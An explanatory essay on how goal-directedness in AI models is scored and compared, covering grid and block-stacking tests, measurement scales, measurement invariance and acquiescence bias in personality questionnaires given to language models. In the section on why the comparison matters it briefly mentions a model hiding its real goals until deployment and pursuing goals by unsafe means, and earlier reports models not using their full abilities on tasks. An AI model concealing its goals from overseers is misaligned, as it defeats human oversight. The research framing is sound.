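# Comparing goal-directedness scores across AI model families, versions and architectures

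## What would it mean to say that one AI system is more goal-directed than another?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour works towards some outcome. People attribute it freely in everyday speech. They say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can say this without believing that anything inside the thermostat represents the intention. Psychologists use the term more narrowly. According to the summary of their literature in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), goal-directed behaviour is purposeful action that a person selects for its outcome, whereas habits and reflexes hardly change when the outcome loses its value.

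AI researchers now have several ways to score goal-directedness, but they do not all measure the same thing. The claim that one model is more goal-directed than another can therefore mean quite different things depending on which method produced the scores.

### An agent in a grid

An agent on a seven-by-seven grid has to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Some of the cells are walls. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave this task to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, by writing the grid out as text.

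The environment is the grid and its rules, for example that an agent stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. Reward is a number that the environment returns at each step. The designer chooses its values, say +10 on the goal square and −1 everywhere else to penalise delay. A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it describes preferences, real or supposed, and an observer can propose one for an agent that never received any reward. The absolute size of these numbers carries no information, because the function still describes the same preferences if the observer doubles every number or adds five to each.

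Suppose the agent walks to the goal square. There are three approaches to assessing how goal-directed that behavior was. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is based on how much better an observer predicts the moves by assuming that the agent is after the goal square than by assuming that it moves at random. Everitt and colleagues' capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) compares what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved by using its capabilities in full. Arghal and colleagues looked for internal representations of the goal with probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from the network's internal activations.

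Some philosophers and researchers doubt that there is a fact about how goal-directed a system is. The prediction approach goes back to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which describing a system by its beliefs and goals is justified when the description helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation of how probable it is, given only a system's behaviour, that the system is an "agent", best described by what it optimises, rather than a "device", best described by a table of inputs and outputs. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, state the view behind this approach, which is that no truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent holds independently of an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure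 the property objectively. Even if they are right, one observer could arguably still compare two systems by applying the same candidate goals and the same model of behaviour to both, but the result would be relative to those choices, and anyone reporting it would have to name them.

### Four things that one score can mix

Suppose instead that the agent fails to arrive, or arrives by a silly route. A low score could have at least four sources.

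An agent may reach a goal without having that goal. For example, an agent that always moves right will reach a goal square that happens to lie to its right, and will look purposeful, but it will miss the square if someone moves it out of the agent's path. Arghal and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour by reflecting, rotating and transposing their grids, and by swapping start and goal. GPT-OSS-20B did about equally well on all of these variants. An agent can also have a goal other than the one in its instructions. In grids with a key that opened nothing, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

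A system that scores low may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. One model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on seven-by-seven grids to 78.7% on fifteen-by-fifteen grids, but it would be odd to conclude that its goal was weaker on the larger grids. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model represented the grid incorrectly and chose moves that made sense given that representation.

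A system may have the ability and not use it. Everitt and colleagues had language models stack blocks whose heights they could learn only through noisy measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one only once. The equivalent in the grid is an agent that can work out the shortest route when a tester asks for it, but otherwise takes the first opening.

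A system may also give up before finishing a task. *Push Your Agent* (2026) isolates this with tasks that require a set number of completed items, and uses an external check of whether the agent continues until it has completed them all. In one of the block tasks, a tower collapses part-way, and the model can rebuild it or stop. However, Everitt and colleagues saw language models get stuck repeating the same output, which would look like persistence if we only counted attempts.

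Researchers disagree about which of the four belong in the concept. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) divide goal-directedness into an intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it. They give competence more weight because an agent that cannot carry out a bad goal does less harm. Everitt and colleagues try to control for competence. On their measure, an agent can be fully goal-directed at a task it does not solve perfectly, as long as it does as well as its abilities allow. Both choices are defensible, but they can give different results for the same pair of models. A new release that is much more capable than its predecessor but no more diligent should score higher on the first kind of measure and the same on the second.

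### The systems to compare

A transformer language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time using its attention mechanism to draw on the text so far. It usually receives its goal as a sentence in the prompt. A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy by acting in an environment and collecting reward, typically without a written goal. An agent that moves around a grid may therefore have a goal only in the sense that training shaped all its behaviour around one square. The two categories overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to tune language models.

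Comparing architectures raises a further difficulty, because different architectures may maintain goals in different ways. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, as it wrote programs in several steps. They could detect an internal encoding of the current step for as long as the model was working on it. This was puzzling because a transformer has no recurrent connections to carry a state forward over many tokens. Their explanation is that the model keeps rereading the goal from the task description and comparing it with the progress visible in the text. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each step to the next, so it could hold on to the goal without rereading it. A method that looks for goals where transformers form them might therefore find nothing in a recurrent network, and that would be poor evidence that the network has no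 goals.

Even among transformers, some pairs of models differ much more than others. Models in the same family share a developer and much of their training data and methods. Models from different families can differ in nearly everything at once, including their data, their size, what the developer rewarded in tuning, and often the harness, which is the software that presents tasks to a model, manages its memory and tools, and passes on its actions. Two versions of one model usually have far more in common. A version is one fixed state, identified by its weights and the settings it runs under, which is why Everitt and colleagues list dated snapshots of the OpenAI and Anthropic models and not just product names. But an update can change the property being tested. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the classical idea of reliability, getting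 the same reading from repeated measurements, assumes that the object stays the same between measurements, and that fine-tuning can change a system internally in ways that nobody observes directly.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This training doesn't require the student to produce those outputs through the same internal process. The student is also often smaller, and may match the teacher's approach to a task without matching its ability.

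### Constructs, instruments and items

Unlike a model's parameter count, goal-directedness is a construct, a property that nobody observes directly and that a tester has to infer from behaviour or internal signals. The instrument is the complete procedure for doing so: the tasks, prompts, interface, scoring rule and method of combining scores. An item is one question or task within the instrument, such as a single grid. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) discusses two properties of items that matter throughout testing: difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is how well an item separates systems at different levels, so an open grid that every model crosses without a wrong move discriminates between none of them.

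Seemingly minor details of a test, such as how it handles overlong runs, can change what the score means. Arghal and colleagues stop a run when the agent has used one and a half times the moves of the shortest path, and count it as unsuccessful. Everitt and colleagues also stop overlong runs, usually at around a hundred steps, but exclude them from the analysis. A slow but persistent agent's overlong runs would therefore lower its success rate under the first rule but not be counted under the second.

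An instrument has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for this, including agreement with related measures and lack of agreement with unrelated ones. Everitt and colleagues offer some evidence of both kinds. Their GD scores ranked eight models in roughly the same order as the models' willingness to rebuild the fallen tower, except for the Gemini models, and the scores did not simply follow task performance.

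### Ranking, distance and "twice as much"

Suppose three successive releases of a model score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on some measure of goal-directedness. The claim that each release is more goal-directed than the last requires only an ordinal scale, where a higher score means more goal-directedness. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking their logarithms, would support this claim equally well.

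A claim about the distance between scores is stronger than a claim about their order. The second update raised the raw score by twice as much as the first, 0.4 against 0.2, but the two updates raised its logarithm equally. If only the order has been established, neither comparison is a fact about the models. Comparing distances requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in the construct and only the unit and zero point are arbitrary. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens drew up this classification of scales in 1946. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, explains its principle using length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which one somebody chose.

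Calling one system "twice as goal-directed" as another requires a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the property. Temperature is the standard example of a scale where such ratios can mislead, and *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, also uses it. A day at 90°F has twice the Fahrenheit reading of a day at 45°F, but in Celsius the readings are 32.2 and 7.2.

Some goal-directedness scores have a zero that does not mark the absence of goal-directedness. Arike and colleagues built a business simulation in which a model picks decisions to maximise profit. They note that a minimally goal-directed model would score about 0.5, because it would have to seek out the worst options to score 0. If two models score 0.6 and 0.9, the second has one and a half times the score of the first, or four times if one subtracts the 0.5 that aimless choice would earn. MEG and GD avoid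 this problem by placing zero at random behaviour, but that does not make them ratio scales of goal-directedness. A GD of 0.5 in the tower-building task means that the model gained half the available centimetres of tower, and it would take a further argument to show that this amounts to half the goal-directedness.

Even ranking two systems may not be possible. Perrier points out that one may be better on some tasks and worse on others, in which case there might be no single scale for ranking them. The evidence from Everitt and colleagues is mildly encouraging, since their eight models kept roughly the same order across four tasks. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers themselves would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Their results give some support for ranking those eight models, but none yet for claims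 about how far apart they are.

### Why anyone wants the comparison

Interest in goal-directedness comes mostly from safety concerns. Everitt and colleagues say that an AI system would have to be excessively goal-directed to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. Arike and colleagues add that a model could not hide its real goals until deployment without being goal-directed, and that goal-directed models are more useful to malicious users because they need less supervision.

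A developer or an outside evaluator may want to follow the trend across releases. An ordinal scale is enough to show whether goal-directedness is rising, but showing that the rise is speeding up requires an interval scale. The test must also leave room for later systems to score higher. GPT-4o already scored very high on most of the tasks that Arike and colleagues had built by the summer of 2024, so a more goal-directed successor could have scored only slightly higher on them.

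Regulators may want a threshold that applies to every developer, and Perrier suggests that validated measures could support levels of oversight or licensing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rough version of this idea, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that assigns levels of intentionality for use as governance thresholds. On its scale for purpose, a purely reactive system is at level 0, and one that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect is at level 1. A threshold can work even if the distances between scores aren't meaningful, but it must mark the same amount of goal-directedness for every developer. Otherwise, one developer's models will face stricter rules than another's equally goal-directed models because the test happens to score them higher. Regulators would also have to decide where to set the threshold, and Arike and colleagues left open what score would indicate that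 a model is dangerously goal-directed.

Finally, researchers want to know whether a safety finding about one model holds for others. Arghal and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B partly for its manageable size, and found that a useless key could divert it from its goal. Someone responsible for a much larger model, or for a model distilled from this one, would want to know whether to expect the same behavior. A score that meant the same thing for both systems would be one piece of evidence about how similar they are in this respect. Arghal and colleagues have not tested their methods on other architectures, scales or training regimes, and leave that to future work.

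## When does the same score mean the same thing for two groups of systems?

Psychologists who compare countries or age groups have the same problem as someone who compares models from two developers: the items of a test may reflect the same trait differently in different groups. The condition they need is measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993 and which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply to language models:

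F(x | trait, group) = F(x | trait)

Here F is the distribution of scores, the probability of scoring x or less. The left side describes systems that have a given level of the trait and belong to a given group. The right side describes systems with that level of the trait, regardless of group. Invariance holds if, once we know a system's goal-directedness, also knowing its model family doesn't help us predict its score.

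*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that invariance doesn't require the groups to score equally. If one family really is more goal-directed, an invariant test should give it higher scores. When invariance fails, according to Sühr and colleagues, the test could be flawed or the construct itself could differ between the groups.

They also see no reason to assume invariance between language models. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions will raise its unweighted average score, but it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

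### A linear model of one item

To see where invariance can fail, it helps to write down how an item score might depend on the trait:

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected score of a system whose trait level is zero. The loading is the number of points the score gains per unit of the trait. The error is everything else that affects the score, and it averages zero.

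Take two invented model families, A and B, and an item with a loading of 0.6 in both. The intercept is 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, perhaps because B's developer trained on many similar puzzles. A model from each family has a trait level of 0.5. Their expected scores are:

A: 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50

B: 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65

The two models are equally goal-directed, and the whole gap of 0.15 comes from the item. If a regulator set a threshold at a score of 0.60, models from family A would reach it at a trait level of about 0.67 and models from family B at about 0.42.

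If B's intercept stays at 0.35 but its loading drops to 0.3, both families score 0.50 at a trait level of 0.5, and a tester who checked only that level would find no difference between them. But when the trait rises from 0.5 to 1.0, A's score gains 0.30 and B's gains only 0.15. The item favours B below 0.5 and A above it, so adding a constant to B's scores would not fix the comparison.

### What each level of invariance permits

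The general condition is hard to check directly because it covers the entire distribution of scores. Researchers instead compare the parts of the linear model between the two groups, adding one requirement at a time.

Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same trait in every group, though the intercepts and loadings may differ. It would fail if grid tasks and block-stacking tasks both reflected goal-directedness in family A, but grid tasks reflected mainly the ability to read a map in family B. Configural invariance alone does not justify any numerical comparison between groups.

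Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one unit of the trait corresponds to the same number of points in every group. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers may then compare how strongly the trait is related to other variables, as long as they don't standardise the results within each group. An evaluator could ask, for example, whether goal-directedness rises faster with training compute in one family than in another. Gains between releases would also be comparable, provided each family's intercepts had stayed the same from release to release. Levels would still not be comparable, so it is wrong to compare the scores of 0.50 and 0.65 even though that pair satisfies metric invariance.

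Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so that systems with the same trait level have the same expected score and group averages are comparable. It is needed to claim that one developer's models are on average more goal-directed than another's, or to rank developers by their average scores. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) make the same point about countries, writing that researchers cannot confidently rank them by their means without scalar invariance.

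Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for it because it has no direct bearing on comparisons of group means. But it matters for decisions about single systems. Suppose two models have an expected score of 0.50, the threshold is 0.60, and the errors follow a normal distribution. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 crosses the threshold by chance about 2% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 0.10 crosses it about 16% of the time.

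Comparing individuals also raises a problem that none of the four levels solves. Scalar invariance means that equal traits give equal expected scores. A tester has the score and wants to infer the trait, which is the reverse inference, and Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that it needs more. Under scalar invariance, the best estimate of a system's trait from its total score is

(1 − ω) × group mean + ω × face value

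where the face value is the trait level that the score would imply if it contained no error, and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the trait. The less reliable the test, the more the estimate leans towards the group mean. Suppose two models have scores with a face value of 2. If both families have a mean of 0 but ω is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the best estimates are 1.6 and 1.2. If ω is 0.8 in both but the second family's mean is 0.5, they are 1.6 and 1.7.

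Sočan finds that the discrepancy can be fairly small when ω is high and similar in both groups. Someone evaluating an AI model is arguably better placed to achieve this than a clinical psychologist, because a model can work through thousands of items without getting tired, and longer tests are usually more reliable. But the added reliability only helps once scalar invariance holds.

### Testing the levels with factor analysis

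Researchers estimate the loadings from how items vary together. Under the linear model, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings and the trait's variance, if the items' errors are uncorrelated. An item's mean is its intercept plus its loading times the group's mean trait level. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis finds the parameter values that best reproduce the observed means and covariances in all groups at once.

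The analyst first fits a model with the same structure in every group and lets the parameter values differ. If the model fits acceptably and the standardised loadings are above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, configural invariance is plausible. The analyst then constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, and afterwards the intercepts too. Each constraint normally worsens the fit because it leaves fewer free parameters, so the analyst checks whether the fit gets much worse.

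One answer uses the chi-square statistic, which measures the discrepancy between the data and a statistical model's predictions. The analyst subtracts the freer model's chi-square from the constrained model's and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, given how many parameters the constraint removed. Leitgöb and colleagues describe this test as often too restrictive and sensitive to sample size. With enough data it rejects the constrained model over trivial differences, but it may miss large differences when the sample is very small, which is a concern when only a few dozen AI systems are available to test.

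Many researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated. It is close to 1 for a good model. By a convention drawn from simulations, researchers usually accept a constraint if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an introduction for political scientists, notes that one popular set of cut-offs comes from simulations with two groups, and that later work proposed allowing a fall of up to 0.02 for equal loadings when there are more than ten groups.

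Factor analysis also can't distinguish some biases shared by every item from a real difference in the trait, even with more data. The trait has no natural zero, so the analyst has to fix one, usually by setting one group's mean to zero. Suppose that every item has a loading of 0.6 and that every intercept is 0.15 higher in family B. A model with equal intercepts and a trait mean 0.25 higher in family B would fit perfectly, because 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Invariance tests can find items that behave differently from the others, but they can't find a bias that all the items share in this way. To separate such a bias from the trait, a tester needs evidence from outside the set, or items on which the bias and the trait move scores in opposite directions.

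### Items that work differently in one group

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if systems from different groups with the same trait level have different expected scores on it. DIF is uniform when the intercepts differ, so one group has the same advantage at every trait level. It is non-uniform when the loadings differ, so the advantage grows, shrinks or changes direction, as it did when B's loading fell to 0.3. The grids with a useless key may have DIF. If GPT-OSS-20B went for the key because it had learned from games that keys matter, then an equally goal-directed model with less exposure to games might score higher on those grids.

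An analyst can look for DIF by predicting each item score from both the trait and group membership. If group membership still makes a difference once the trait is accounted for, the item has uniform DIF. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that this method needs smaller samples than multi-group factor analysis, but that its standard form assumes equal loadings. To find non-uniform DIF, the analyst has to add a term that lets the effect of the trait depend on the group. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists the modification index as a common method within factor analysis. The index estimates how much the fit would improve if the analyst dropped one constraint.

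An analyst can still compare groups after finding a few bad items. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets those items have different parameters in each group and uses the remaining items to put the groups on a common scale. Researchers disagree about how many items must remain. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a rule that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough, whereas the introduction for political scientists gives a minimum of half the items. A few studies have found partial invariance insufficient, but in a detailed 2019 simulation, Pokropek and colleagues found that it worked under various conditions.

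I think how the analyst chose the items matters more than how many there are. Suppose that three of five items favour family B by 0.15 relative to the other two. Either the three are biased towards B or the two are biased against it, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The analyst needs a substantive reason to assume that the majority are unbiased, such as knowing that B's developer trained on tasks like those in the three items. With more than two families, the unbiased items may also differ from pair to pair, so that the analyst ends up comparing A and B on grids but A and C on towers.

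### Reliability and stable rankings

Test developers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items of a test vary together. Ten equally good items that correlate at 0.6 with one another have an alpha of 0.94, which most people would consider excellent. But alpha depends only on variances and covariances within a group, which intercepts don't affect, so adding 0.15 to every score in family B would leave its alpha at 0.94.

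Alpha doesn't guarantee equal loadings either. If family B's loadings and the standard deviations of its errors are both half of family A's, the items correlate equally strongly in both families and alpha is the same. But a one-unit increase in the trait raises B's score by only half as many points as A's. A high alpha in each family therefore shows that the items are consistent with each other within that family, but not that the two families' scores are on the same scale.

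A ranking compares systems directly, but it can be stable and still be wrong, because an advantage that belongs to one model family can persist through changes in the test. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) placed twenty language models on two axes of cultural values. Their order held across changes of role, topic, language and sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), even though absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. That is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on those particular choices, but it can't show that the order is right.

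The invented families show how. Go back to equal loadings of 0.6 and intercepts of 0.20 and 0.35, and test two models from each:

| Model | Trait level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

B1 scores highest although it is less goal-directed than both of A's models, and B2 scores above A2. If the intercepts stay the same, repeating the test a thousand times will only give the same wrong order more precisely. Didenko and colleagues mention a real mechanism of this kind. If the answer that counts is always in the same slot, a model's bias toward that slot adds a fixed amount to its score. The rough agreement between the four block-stacking tasks of Everitt and colleagues has the same limitation, since a family that is unusually good at that kind of task could score higher on all four.

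### Is full invariance too much to ask?

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey research, especially across many countries, so some methodologists relax it. The Bayesian approach lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, while the alignment method assumes that most of them agree and a few differ a lot. In a comparison of liberal notions of democracy across 60 countries, alignment gave reasonably precise national averages, but the Bayesian approach did not.

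*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues, more radically, that much non-invariance is an arithmetical effect of scales with fixed end points. A yes-or-no item with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, but at a mean of 0.95 the variance is only 0.0475, because almost everyone gives the same answer. Covariances between items shrink too, so a linear analysis may report different loadings even when respondents in two countries understood the questions in the same way. The paper concludes that a failed invariance test does not establish whether people understood the items differently.

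They also call the failure inconsequential, because in their data it didn't change how an overall index related to other variables. Their main example is an index of emancipative values (roughly, support for personal freedom and equal opportunities). *Misconceptions of measurement equivalence* had already used that index to argue that items can form an index that relates strongly to other variables across countries, even when the items aren't closely correlated among individuals. On this view, a measure should be judged by how it relates to other variables.

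Part of the disagreement is about whether an index is a reflective or a formative measure. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the items jointly define the construct, as income and education might define social status, and they need not correlate. Factor analysis assumes a reflective measure. An index that added up intention and competence, the two parts into which Arike and colleagues divide goal-directedness, could well be formative, and a failed factor analysis would then be weak evidence against it.

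*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2023) rejects all of this. It finds no adequate theoretical argument for treating values as formative, and says that Welzel and colleagues ignore the problems this creates for validating an instrument. It points out that factor models for ordered categories can already handle scales with end points. It also argues that validation through external links is circular, because a correlation across countries is informative only if the scores are already comparable. Two examples show that violations of invariance can distort conclusions substantially. The reply, *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), maintains the original position and offers a mathematical proof that non-invariance arises from differences in group means on closed scales.

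The point about closed scales applies to AI tests, where success rates can't exceed 100% and strong models often come close. A linear analysis of a weak family and a strong one may well produce unequal loadings for that reason alone. Using harder items and a statistical model that allows for ceilings is a better response than trusting the raw averages, which the ceiling also compresses.

Welzel's position implies that a tester who averages over many items may tolerate quirks in single items if the average predicts something that matters, such as how long a model persists at unfamiliar work. Meuleman and colleagues object that the measure of persistence might favour the same model family as the test does, in which case the two would agree because they share a bias.

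Adding tasks reduces the error from quirks of particular tasks, but not the error from an advantage that comes from something the tasks share, such as their prompt format or harness. Suppose each item favours one family or the other by about 0.15, independently of the rest. Over 100 items, most of this cancels, and the average is off by only about 0.015. If every item favours the same family by 0.15, the average is off by 0.15 however many items there are.

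## What went wrong when human questionnaires were given to language models?

Tests of invariance can miss a bias that affects every item in the same way, unless the bias and the trait push answers to some items in opposite directions. Personality questionnaires contain such items. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Psychologists call the first statement forward-keyed, because agreeing with it indicates more of the trait, and the second reverse-keyed. A respondent who agrees with both is probably not responding to what the statements mean.

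Researchers have used these questionnaires to describe the personalities of dozens of language models. The scores often look consistent and differ between models, but much of that difference seems to have little to do with personality.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the questionnaire online.

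Each answer is a number from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). To put both kinds of item on one scale, the researchers flipped the reverse-keyed answers by subtracting them from 6. They then defined a respondent's agree bias as the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items. A respondent who answers consistently should score near 0, while a program that always answers 5 scores 5 − 1 = 4.

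The average agree bias in humans was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of about 1.5, which would be very unusual for a person (p < 0.005). GPT-4's bias was 0.6, larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

A second experiment used the BFI-2, a newer questionnaire with twelve items for each of the five traits. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ from one another, but the GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1. The researchers therefore created variation artificially, in three settings. In the first two, each model answered as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing, with either a new conversation for every item or all the items in one conversation. In the third, they used no personas and fixed the answer to the first item, then let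 the model continue from there.

In human data, the items of the BFI-2 form five clear groups, one per trait, with forward- and reverse-keyed items pulling in opposite directions. None of the three models reproduced this pattern in any setting. The fit statistics for the persona settings tell a similar story. In each pair of numbers, the first comes from a single conversation and the second from separate ones:

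| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
| Humans | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The usual requirement is a CFI of at least 0.95, so the human data don't pass either. (The human figure in the last column also comes from the 50-item questionnaire.) The human and GPT data differ most clearly when the analysis divides each trait into three facets, for example sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. This brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but makes the fit worse for both GPT models. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree makes the human fit acceptable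 or nearly so, but for the language models the calculation failed to find a solution.

GPT-4's alpha was nevertheless higher than that of the human respondents. Anyone who checked only reliability would have concluded that the questionnaire worked better on GPT-4 than on people. Measurement invariance had already failed at the configural level, so Sühr and colleagues did not compare loadings and intercepts between groups.

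The later position paper by Sühr and colleagues gives an example of this with the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect openness. The item's loading on openness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 across 100 repetitions of the questionnaire with GPT-4. With standardised scores, squaring the loading gives the share of variance the trait explains, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

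The position paper also warns against being reassured by average scores that resemble people's. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item will score exactly 3 on any trait with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so it will look like a fairly typical person.

### Separating the trait from the bias

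Results from three models from 2023 and a hundred invented personas are weak evidence about language models in general. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models without personas, treating each model as one respondent. Ten were proprietary, including models from the Claude and GPT-5.4 series, and 46 had open weights. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with a new conversation for every item and the temperature set to zero. The comparison group was 20,993 people.

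The analysis starts from a simple equation for one answer:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 if answers run from 1 to 5. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is a respondent's tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of content. Averaging over many items removes most of the error, which leaves

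forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2m − trait + bias

Suppose one model has a trait level of 4 and no bias, and another has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. Both average 4 on the forward-keyed items, so they would get the same score on a questionnaire with only such items. On the reverse-keyed items, the first averages 2 and the second 4. The trait level equals the scale midpoint of 3 plus half the difference between the forward and reverse means (4 and 3 for the two models). The bias equals the average of those means minus the midpoint (0 and 1). The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues reported is twice this bias, so GPT-4's 0.6 means that its answers were about 0.3 points too high on average, whatever the item.

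The same two equations show whether trait or bias is responsible for the differences within a whole group of respondents. If the trait and the bias are independent of each other, the covariance of the two means across respondents is

covariance = variance of bias − variance of trait

because the bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs. When respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the correlation is negative. When they differ mostly in bias, both means rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. Each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two variances, so dividing by that sum gives the correlation. It follows that

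share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

The correlation ranged from −0.69 (agreeableness) to −0.82 (neuroticism) among people, and from +0.61 (agreeableness) to +0.81 (extraversion) among language models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models answered all 300 items with the same number, but removing them only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The correlations for the ten proprietary models were weaker but still positive and well outside the human range, though ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

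These percentages describe the differences between models, not the share of each answer that bias determines. They can be high because biases are large or because the models hardly differ in the trait. Both seem to be true here, since the models' estimated trait levels clustered around the midpoint. That clustering is hard to interpret, because a model that ignores what the items mean will have equal forward and reverse means, and the formula will then put its trait at exactly the midpoint. The cause matters little for ranking models, though, because a ranking depends only on the differences between them.

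Sühr and colleagues had suggested that agree bias might come from training on human feedback, if human raters prefer models that agree with them. The larger sample makes this less likely as a general explanation, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Each model's bias was also stable within one type of instrument, so repeating the questionnaire would not average it away.

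Bigger models were not much less biased. Across the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. When a developer compares a small model with its larger successor, a change in score may therefore come partly from a change in bias.

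### High reliability without a trait

Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. To see how it affects reliability, they added 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, for which they had answers from 1,507 people. Some of the resulting 29 instruments had only forward-keyed items, and others were split evenly between forward- and reverse-keyed items.

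Among the language models, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which a test developer would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to around zero. Among people, the proportion of reverse-keyed items mattered much less, with a correlation of −0.41, and answers remained consistent on balanced instruments.

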